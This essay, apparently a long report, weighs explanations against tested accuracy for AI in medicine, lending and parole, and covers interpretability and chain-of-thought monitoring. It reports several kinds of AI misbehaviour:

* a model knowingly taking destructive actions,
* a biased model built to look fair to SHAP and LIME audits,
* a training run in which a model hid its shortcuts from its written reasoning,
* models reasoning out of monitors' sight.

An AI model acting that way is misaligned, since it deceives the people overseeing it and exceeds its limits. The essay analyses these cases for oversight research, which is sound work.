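In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic released the model anyway, which may have been reasonable, since it behaved about as well overall as one of its recent predecessors. But the case shows that a worrying finding about a model's internals does not necessarily stop a release.

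Anthropic has held a model back, apparently because of what people could do with it rather than anything the company had found inside it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first gave a Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. In September, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which are also evidence from behaviour.

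If a company says beforehand what would stop a release, it is easier to tell whether a finding could have done so. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor that Anthropic released in November, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. He wants to know how high one of the biology scores would have had to be to cross it. He thinks the method usually leads to good decisions, though he disputes one of them. Anthropic's September account of the model's internal activity similarly does not specify a result that would have delayed the release.

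Regulators do better on this point. If a program doesn't let doctors review its recommendations, the FDA treats it as a device, and its maker may need the agency's permission to sell it. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that doesn't understand a model it has purchased must consider it unfit for purpose. But these regulators usually know less about a model than its developer does. Expert review would be more convincing if the people with the power to refuse a system also had the developer's access and tools.

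### When the reviewers are wrong

Reviewers can make mistakes, and they can become too close to the companies they review. They may depend on a company for access or hope to work there. A lay person who cannot assess a model's explanation probably cannot assess an expert's review of it either, so she may have no way to notice these problems. Germany's constitutional court refused to let expert testing replace the public's own check on voting machines.

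The faults in New York City's DNA software came to light only after a judge ordered the disclosure of its code. By then, people had faced prosecution on evidence that insiders had accepted, which supports the objection that expert review is not enough. The episode also supports the usual reply that independent auditors can catch what the first reviewers missed.

A second review helps most when it uses different methods from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain type of fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same tool and it cannot detect that fault, both will miss it every time. An auditor therefore needs its own methods as well as its own source of income.

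Supporters of expert review also rely on liability, which gives a company a reason to want an honest review because it must pay for the harm its system causes. This works reasonably well for AI that reads medical scans, because a missed tumour eventually shows and the patient can sue. It works badly for loans when few wrongly refused applicants find out. If only one in 200 does and wins €10,000, each wrongful refusal costs the bank an average of €50 in damages, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Regulators could strengthen the incentive by auditing refusals and fining the bank for all the wrongful ones they find, without waiting for applicants to sue.

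The public can judge some things about a reviewer without training in machine learning. If the law requires disclosure, citizens can find out who paid for the review, whether it covered the version now in use, and whether the reviewer has ever rejected a system. These facts give them better grounds for trust than a company's assurance that experts have looked at its model. A refused applicant would still need someone to look at her file, because a model can pass a sound review and still be wrong about her.

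## The case that tested results matter more than explanations

People can measure how often a model makes mistakes without understanding how it works. If an AI scan reader misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, a hospital has a reason to use it even if no reviewer can explain how it works. People who take this position don't object to explanations, but they think good test results can justify using a system without one, and that requiring explanations will sometimes lead to worse decisions.

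The argument matters most where an opaque system performs better than one people can read. Readable models often do about as well on data that fits in a spreadsheet, so a lender may not have to choose between performance and readability, but a hospital that wants help with scans or difficult diagnoses may face that choice.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain when he wrote in 2019. Doctors nevertheless had good evidence that both drugs helped.

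Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to follow, but it took a series of clinical trials to show that it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people developed more lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

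London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing deserves more trust than theory, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk. He sets strict conditions for using an opaque model. Doctors should use it only for the task on which developers have tested it. Developers should try it on data from several settings, then compare it with standard care in trials measuring results that matter to patients. Someone should keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

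The comparison with drugs supports these conditions better than it supports relying on an accuracy score. A drug trial measures whether patients who took the drug did better, while an accuracy score measures only how often a model's answers match known answers.

A well-known neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated those with asthma as less likely to die than average. They did survive more often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about what happens under normal treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task, such as deciding who needs intensive care. That is fair, but a hospital has to notice that the tasks differ. Testing the network on past records would not have revealed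 the problem, because its prediction about asthma was correct in those records.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes a similar case in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says that doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, and that "judicious testing should be enough" for AI too. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours, and nine of its last ten such predictions were right. It is too late for treatment, so the doctor should call the family, and an explanation of the prediction would not change that.

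Shah, a prominent defender of opaque medical AI, limits this argument to medicine. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a model automatically denies people bail, loans, housing or job interviews.

### What makes an opaque system reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing an AI system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor who knows that the program is reliable has good reason to believe its next dose is right, even if she cannot follow the calculation. A run of lucky results from an unreliable program would not give her that reason.

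They take four grounds for calling a system reliable from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result depends on core features of the model or on some arbitrary simplification in it.
- **Track record.** People have built and used similar systems before, with known successes and failures.
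- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

This is a higher standard than a good test score. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might score well on a test but would still fail the standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

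Durán and Jongsma object, as Rudin does, that a tool which explains an opaque model is a second program that people have to trust. They accept that insight into a model's workings can add to the evidence that it is reliable, but they would not make trust depend on an explanation. Their disagreement with people who demand explanations is therefore narrower than it first appears.

Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A regulator that relies on one hospital's results may therefore approve a system that works less well elsewhere.

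Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Similarly, a score may correctly put a prisoner's risk of reoffending at 30%, but the parole board must still decide whether that is too high. It can explain that part of its decision without understanding the model.

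### Justification, fairness and disagreement

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that three purposes people expect explanations to serve can each be met without them. Buijsman summarises her arguments before criticising them.

One job of an explanation is to justify a decision-maker's belief. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, argues that a reliable process is enough to do this. People trust a thermometer because it is reliable, even if they don't know how it works. A model's reliability may likewise give a loan officer good reason to expect an applicant to default, but it doesn't settle what he owes her, since "our model is usually right" gives her nothing to dispute.

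Explanations are also meant to prevent discrimination. Krishnan argues that an auditor can find bias from the distribution of results, and that developers can reduce it with techniques that don't require a readable model. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* supports her, pointing out that researchers have found biases in systems nobody could explain and arguing that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with bias.

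Suppose a bank refuses 30% of men and 40% of women with similar incomes and payment records. An auditor can see that gap without knowing how the model works. It is harder to tell whether the model is wrong about women more often, because the bank never learns which of the refused women would have repaid. An explanation would not reveal this either, but it might show that the model penalises part-time work. The auditor could then check whether part-time workers who got loans repaid them less often.

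The last purpose of an explanation is to help a person decide what to do when her judgement differs from the model's output. Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which information the model used. If the model did not have a patient's latest blood test, the doctor has a good reason to prefer her own judgement. But if the model used the same information she did, the list of inputs doesn't help her decide which conclusion is right. Buijsman doubts Krishnan's solution because, in experiments, showing people how much each input counted did little to improve their decisions. This evidence is indirect, since Krishnan proposes listing the inputs rather than showing their weights.

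### Whether AI faces a higher standard than people

Defenders of opaque AI often complain of a double standard. London notes that doctors routinely adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses using judgement nobody else can inspect, and that two equally qualified doctors might disagree. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject two assumptions behind the demand for explanations: that medical AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they could not fully explain.

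Maclure replied that courts make up for the opacity of individual minds by requiring reasons and allowing appeals. Buijsman extends this to other high-stakes decisions. Colleagues can judge whether a person's stated reasons support her decision, even if those reasons are an imperfect record of her thinking. He suspects that people developed the habit of explaining themselves because it improves joint decisions, as the habit takes too much effort to have survived otherwise.

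AI systems also make mistakes people would not expect. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Patients and managers have some idea of how a tired doctor or a prejudiced official goes wrong, and institutions have had a long time to adapt to such mistakes. This is a good reason to hold AI to a different standard, with more testing in unusual conditions, but it does not show that each decision needs an explanation.

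If results matter most, people should be tested on theirs too. A bank that tests its model every month but never checks its loan officers' decisions holds the officers to a lower standard.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that suggests demanding explanations could mean giving up a lot of diagnostic accuracy. They tested MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients step by step, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

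*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, describes how the test works. The system or the physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers each request and reveals only what was asked for. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result that fits the case. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

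MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks tests that would distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks for errors. All five debate before each step.

Because one language model ran the exam and a second marked it, the researchers had physicians check both. Physicians reviewed 508 of the first model's answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the second model on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

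If no explainable system performs as well, a hospital that refuses to use MAI-DxO could miss up to 47 correct diagnoses per 100 cases like these. The real number is probably smaller, because Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists who could take on such cases. The jump from 22% to 36% shows how much the physicians' score depends on their working conditions. All 304 cases came from a journal's series of diagnostic puzzles, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

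The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary care, and the gap there is still 33 points. But both sets of cases were simulations, and as EconoTimes notes, they do not show whether patients would get better treatment or be healthier. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study should show how accurate the system is outside a simulation, but it will not show whether physicians who use it make better decisions.

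Diagnosis also suits this position unusually well, because a doctor can often check the system's answer with a further test, which a parole board cannot do.

### What patients want

Patients' attitudes give some support to the case for tested results. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that many people may distrust opaque algorithms in medicine despite philosophical arguments for them, but they doubt that transparency is the main remedy. They cite a few qualitative studies on why patients accept medical AI. The reasons, none of which requires an explanation of the algorithm, include a reliable system, properly trained physicians, better diagnosis and a physician who stays involved.

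These qualitative studies are thin evidence for a general rule. They can show people's reasons but not how common each reason is, and they concern medicine, where patient and doctor usually want the same result. A loan applicant has less reason to trust a bank that profits from refusing her, or at least from charging her more.

Patients' wish to keep a physician involved also complicates the argument from accuracy. If a doctor makes the final decision, the system's 83% accuracy describes the advice she receives, not the patient's diagnosis.

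### Accurate advice and inaccurate decisions

Buijsman replies that even someone who cares only about results should often want explanations, because an AI system in a high-stakes setting rarely decides alone. The law may require a human to make the final decision, and that person can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

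Buijsman cites a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues as an example of people ignoring good advice. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They earned extra money for correct answers. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

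Stubbornness alone cannot explain that result. When a person and a system disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, so the accuracy of the final decisions is

both right + (share who keep their answer × only the person right) + (share who switch × only the system right)

If people start at 55.5% accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, both would be right on 47.7% of reviews, only the person on 7.8%, and only the system on 38.3%. If people then switch to the system's answer in 28% of all disagreements, their accuracy would be 47.7 + (0.72 × 7.8) + (0.28 × 38.3), or about 64%, a gain of more than eight percentage points. They gained less than this, so either they switched mainly when the system was wrong, or the advice on the reviews they saw was less than 86% accurate. The experiment still suggests that good advice may not help, but it does not show that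 reluctance to switch was the cause.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how far Microsoft's 83% accuracy might fall if physicians made the final diagnosis. Suppose physicians who would be right 36% of the time alone kept their own diagnosis in 72% of disagreements. Under the same assumptions, about 49% of the final diagnoses would be correct, which is better than 36% but loses most of the system's advantage.

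Physicians may be more willing to take AI advice than the people judging hotel reviews. In a randomised study described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had made them. Similar adoption rates don't show good judgement, though, because a doctor who accepts all advice equally readily will also accept wrong advice.

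People respond only a little to a system's accuracy. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman ran with two colleagues, the system's accuracy made no statistical difference to how often participants were right, and they always did worse than the system.

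People can also follow a system too readily. In 2022, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. The group with the more accurate system also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua found that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps only if the advice is poor enough to need correcting.

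In an experiment with 758 consultants from the firm BCG, the effect of using AI depended on the task. Consultants who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, performed 40% better than their colleagues at inventing products, but their answers were 23% worse on a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context. The fall was 29% among those who had received a short training session on using the model, compared with 16% among those without training. Current models are much more capable, so the result on the second task might now be different. But better models could also make the recruiters' problem worse by giving people even less reason to check.

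A system's accuracy can also change after people have learned to trust it. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it just as much after it began to make more mistakes. The change hurt most the people who had relied on it most while it was accurate.

These studies show that a regulator should not assume people's decisions will be as accurate as the model they use. They are weaker evidence that explanations would solve this problem. The recruiters stopped checking because the system was usually right, and they might have stopped reading its explanations for the same reason. Buijsman accepts that common kinds of explanation have so far done little to improve people's decisions, though he thinks better ones would help.

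An argument based only on results can lead to full automation as easily as to explanations, depending on how well people and the system work together. If people turn 86% accurate advice into decisions that are right 54% of the time, the simplest way to improve the results is to remove the people. This is hard to dispute for hotel reviews. For parole or a cancer diagnosis, the law in many places would not allow it, and patients want a person involved in their diagnosis.

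### Correcting mistakes over time

Buijsman also argues that institutions have a harder time finding and fixing their mistakes if nobody knows why the mistakes happened. A test measures a system's accuracy on one occasion, but institutions also improve through these corrections.

A person may contest a decision because the data were wrong or incomplete, or because the reasoning was bad. To show a problem with the data, she needs to know only what data the system used, as with the payment wrongly recorded as missed. For disputing the reasoning, Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation. If the facts are right but the model weighs them badly, the person has to know how it weighed them before she can argue that it should have weighed them differently.

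To get round this, Henin and Le Métayer propose that the person suggest a different rule, such as ignoring missed payments more than two years old, and that the institution test whether its own rule gives better results overall. Buijsman likes the idea but points out that nobody knows exactly where an opaque model draws the line between approval and refusal. If an alternative model would have approved the applicant, the bank still has to find out whether that model is better in general or just happens to favour her.

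Developers face the same problem when they try to stop a mistake from recurring. They could guess why the driving software reacted to the moon, since it is round and about the right colour, but the causes of many faults are less obvious. If developers knew which part of the model caused a fault, they might be able to repair that part instead of retraining the model and hoping the fault disappears.

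The benefit can be large even if the explainable system starts out worse. Imagine an opaque system that makes 100 mistakes a year and never improves, and an explainable one that makes 120 in its first year but lets its developers cut that number by a tenth each year. The explainable system makes 108 in its second year and 97 in its third. After five years it has made about 491 in total, against 500 for the opaque one.

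The example depends entirely on the rate of repair, and opaque systems improve too. Developers can train a model on the cases it got wrong without knowing why it failed. If this retraining removed even 1% of the opaque system's mistakes a year, that system would still be ahead after five years, with about 490 mistakes. Buijsman admits that his hope for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Even when developers understand a fault, they have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it, and changes to its internal workings can have unintended effects.

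### When the results are better anyway

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, even though people have trouble relying on it and correcting it, then results give no reason to object to it. He doubts this will happen often when people must either follow a system's output or actively disagree with it, and he would rather give AI other roles, but he doesn't rule it out. Anyone who still objects to such a system must appeal to something other than results, such as people's interest in standing up for themselves.

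Comparing results makes the dispute easier to settle in a particular case. A hospital could randomly assign some doctors to work with an opaque system, some with an explainable one and some alone, and then compare their patients' results. If the patients of doctors using the opaque system do best, the argument from results favours that system. London's conditions already require something close to this, because he wants trials that measure results for patients.

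In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) describe what the law might look like if it relied mainly on testing. They propose testing systems before and after deployment, having independent bodies evaluate high-risk systems, and holding developers liable when their systems fail. In their view, a system that has not been fully tested is unsuitable for high-stakes use, even if people can understand it. They would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant, and they do not want testing to become an excuse for secrecy.

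A law like this can work only if someone can find out how often a system is wrong. A bank could estimate how many of its refusals are mistaken by approving a few of those applicants at random. If it would normally refuse 10,000 people a year, it could lend to 200 of them. If 120 repaid, roughly 60% of its refusals would be mistaken, and finding this out would have cost the bank 80 bad loans. A parole board could in principle do the same, but it would have to release prisoners it considers dangerous to see what they do. Few boards would accept that, so the evidence this position depends on is likely to stay incomplete for parole.

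## Whether explanations match what the model does

A parole board or a bank that cannot count its own errors has more reason to want an explanation of its model, but a false explanation will not help. Nobody can follow an opaque model's calculation well enough to compare an explanation with it, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They may scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes, build a model with a known bias and see whether the explanation reveals it, or alter the factors cited in the explanation and see whether the output changes. An explanation that fails such a test is unfaithful, but passing does not guarantee that it will be right about the next case.

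### Feature attribution

SHAP divides credit for an output among the inputs by adding them one at a time and averaging each input's effect over every possible order. Suppose an opaque lending model estimates a 10% chance of default for a customer with no missed payments and a low debt ratio. A missed payment alone raises this to 20%, a high debt ratio alone raises it to 14%, and the two together raise it to 40%. The refused applicant has both, so SHAP divides the increase of 30 percentage points between them.

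| Order | Missed payment adds | Debt ratio adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 10 | 20 |
| Debt ratio first | 26 | 4 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 18 | 12 |

These numbers are correct by SHAP's definition, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. Correcting the record of the missed payment would lower the applicant's risk from 40% to 14%, and the bank would approve her. But she sees that the missed payment accounts for 18 points and concludes that her risk would fall only to 22%, which is still too high. The actual drop is larger because fixing either problem removes all of the extra risk that comes from having both, and SHAP attributes only half of that extra risk to the missed payment.

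An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million combinations. Exact shortcuts exist for some types of model, but otherwise the software takes a sample and estimates the rest. It also has to fill in the "absent" inputs, usually with other customers' values, which can produce impossible customers, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

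LIME makes many randomly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Because the alterations are random, a bank that runs LIME twice on the same applicant may get different reasons for the model's decision.

An early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), showed how badly attribution can fail. It tested heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a model. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the model had learned. A faithful map should then have changed completely. Some maps did, but those from certain methods barely changed and still traced the outline of the object. A simple edge detector produces similar pictures without using the model at all.

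LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on artificial records. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack and colleagues, shows how this lets a biased model be made to look fair. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the artificial records. When a record came from a real person, their model discriminated, in one case by using race alone. When the record was artificial, the model used an irrelevant input instead, and the explanations tended to name that input. This deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP. A bank would have to set it up deliberately. An auditor who relied only on LIME or SHAP could miss the discrimination, but could still catch it by comparing decisions about real customers.

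More recent work has not removed these doubts. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten widely used explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. They compared the ratings with what the Act seems to require, including in Article 86, which entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions about them. They read this as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable and short.

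SHAP got the top mark for naming only the inputs that mattered and for naming all of them, though these marks apply only to exact SHAP values. LIME got 2 on each of these two measures, and 1 each for stability and resistance to manipulation.

The overall score for Article 86 is the average of the scores for faithfulness, robustness and brevity, each out of 1. SHAP comes first:

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

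LIME gets 0.4 by the same formula. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short if-then rule, comes second with 0.68. It has the highest score for brevity but the lowest for stability, because its random search can find a different rule on each run. A short explanation is of little use to a claimant if it changes each time she asks. Averaging the scores lets brevity compensate for instability, even though Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as making stability mandatory.

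The ratings are based on published research, not new tests. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then changed every one. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. SHAP's score of 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation seems too high, because Slack and colleagues' biased model could fool SHAP.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object, much as Rudin does, to explaining one model with another. They argue that while the model being explained remains opaque, the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify AI systems' outputs.

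The objection is strong against the claim that a simple model reproduces a complicated one, but weaker against narrower claims, because a statement can be true of a model without describing all of it. For example, a single run of the model with the missed payment removed can confirm the statement "This model would have approved her without the missed payment."

### Counterfactual explanations

Anyone who can run the model can test a counterfactual by changing the input and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, the counterfactual is exactly true of that version of the model. But many other counterfactuals are usually true as well.

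Suppose a bank's model uses 20 yes-or-no facts that a customer could change. There are 20 ways to change one fact, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three, or 1,350 in total. If only 2% of these changes would lead to approval, the bank can choose from 27 true counterfactuals.

Which change is smallest depends on how the bank compares inputs with different units. Under the readable points score, the applicant had 380 points and needed 430. With everything else fixed, she could get there with €25,000 more income or with a debt ratio 17 percentage points lower. Software might divide each change by how much that input typically varies among customers. If incomes vary by €20,000 and ratios by 10 points, the income change measures 1.25 and the ratio change 1.7, so the bank tells her to earn more. If ratios vary by 15 points instead, the ratio change measures only 1.13, and the bank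 tells her to pay off debt. The same file can therefore lead to different advice, depending on which customers the bank compares her with.

Chance can also affect the choice. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a popular program for finding counterfactuals, 5 out of 5 for including only changes that matter but 1 for stability. The stability score was low because DiCE starts its search at random points and may return a different result each time. Two customers with identical files could therefore get different advice without anyone at the bank intending it.

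The bank may also choose counterfactuals that suit its own interests, like the bank in Martens and colleagues' example that kept quiet about the effect of being male. Tests of faithfulness cannot catch this, since everything the bank tells the customer is true. If she could ask what would have happened without the missed payment, or with a different sex on her file, the bank would no longer control which counterfactuals she sees. She would still have to trust its answers unless someone else could run the model.

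### Tools that study a model's internals

At each point in a text, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that this may happen because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

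A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It translates the activity into a much longer list of "features", only a few of which may be active at once, and then rebuilds the original activity from those few. In a common version, training adjusts the autoencoder to keep this sum as low as possible:

error in the rebuilt activity + λ × total feature activity

A high λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction of the model's activity less accurate. Researchers then name a feature, for example "Texas", based on the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is their interpretation, so they test it by strengthening or suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's output changes as they expect.

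Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to show how one active feature led to another, which a list of active features does not show. They trained a network related to a sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They draw the active features for a single prompt as points and their effects on one another as arrows, then remove the minor ones and group the rest by hand. "Error nodes" in the graph mark where the substitute differs from the real model, and nobody can interpret them. The model also draws on particular earlier words at each step. The method copies this selection from the original model, so the graph does not explain it.

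The graph describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers check it by intervening in the real model. In the Dallas and Austin example, suppressing the features for "Dallas" reduced the activity for "Texas" and made Claude name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "say a capital" made it answer with words that were not capitals. These results support the step through "Texas", but the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside it, so an explanation that mentioned only that step would be true but incomplete. The method guarantees that certain internal effects will agree with the graph, which makes some of the checks weaker than they look. The researchers put most weight on changes in what Claude writes.

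Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a hospital had the same success rate with 100 contested recommendations, about 75 would remain unexplained. The examples the researchers published are successes, which they call a biased sample.

Two leading teams have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards work that solves particular problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because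 there is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by Claude and other systems. A full understanding may still be possible, but a hospital should not plan on having one soon.

The tools have improved at narrower tasks. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described the J++ lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into concepts that people can read. It builds on an earlier tool, which estimates how small changes in internal activity affect what comes later in the model and averages these effects over many positions in text. The new version groups similar patterns of activity and largely discards groups that give poor readings. In tests, it detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the result as preliminary.

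A tool like this could help an investigator discover that a lending model represented a customer's ethnicity even though nobody had entered it. The investigator would then have to change the activity representing ethnicity to find out whether it affected the decision. If the tool found nothing, that would be weak evidence that ethnicity played no part, because the tool reads only some of the model's activity.

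### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on the earlier text. But the model can also do part of the reasoning without writing it down.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models' correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often came with invalid written steps, especially on harder problems. The study also tested models with swapped reasoning, and their accuracy collapsed only when the problems were large. This fits the view that models depend on their written reasoning mainly when a task is too large to do without it.

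Written reasoning can be useful even if it does not faithfully describe the whole decision. If a model writes that it will ignore an instruction, a monitor can stop it even if the rest of the text is inaccurate. Researchers call this monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states in its title that each property needs its own evidence. The refused applicant needs faithfulness because she wants to know what led to her refusal. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not establish faithfulness.

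Users may also see only a shortened version of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI deliberately shows only summaries of the reasoning from several of its models, including GPT-5.5. Even if the original reasoning is faithful, users have to trust that the summary left out nothing important.

Training can make written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

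Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. The shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving a little better.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. A bank could make the same mistake if it trained a model never to mention a customer's neighbourhood, because the model might still use the neighbourhood in its decisions.

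Models have also become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 sets of test questions to measure how long a person typically takes on tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates this time at 15 to 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The researchers had expected models to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

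The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. In the institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

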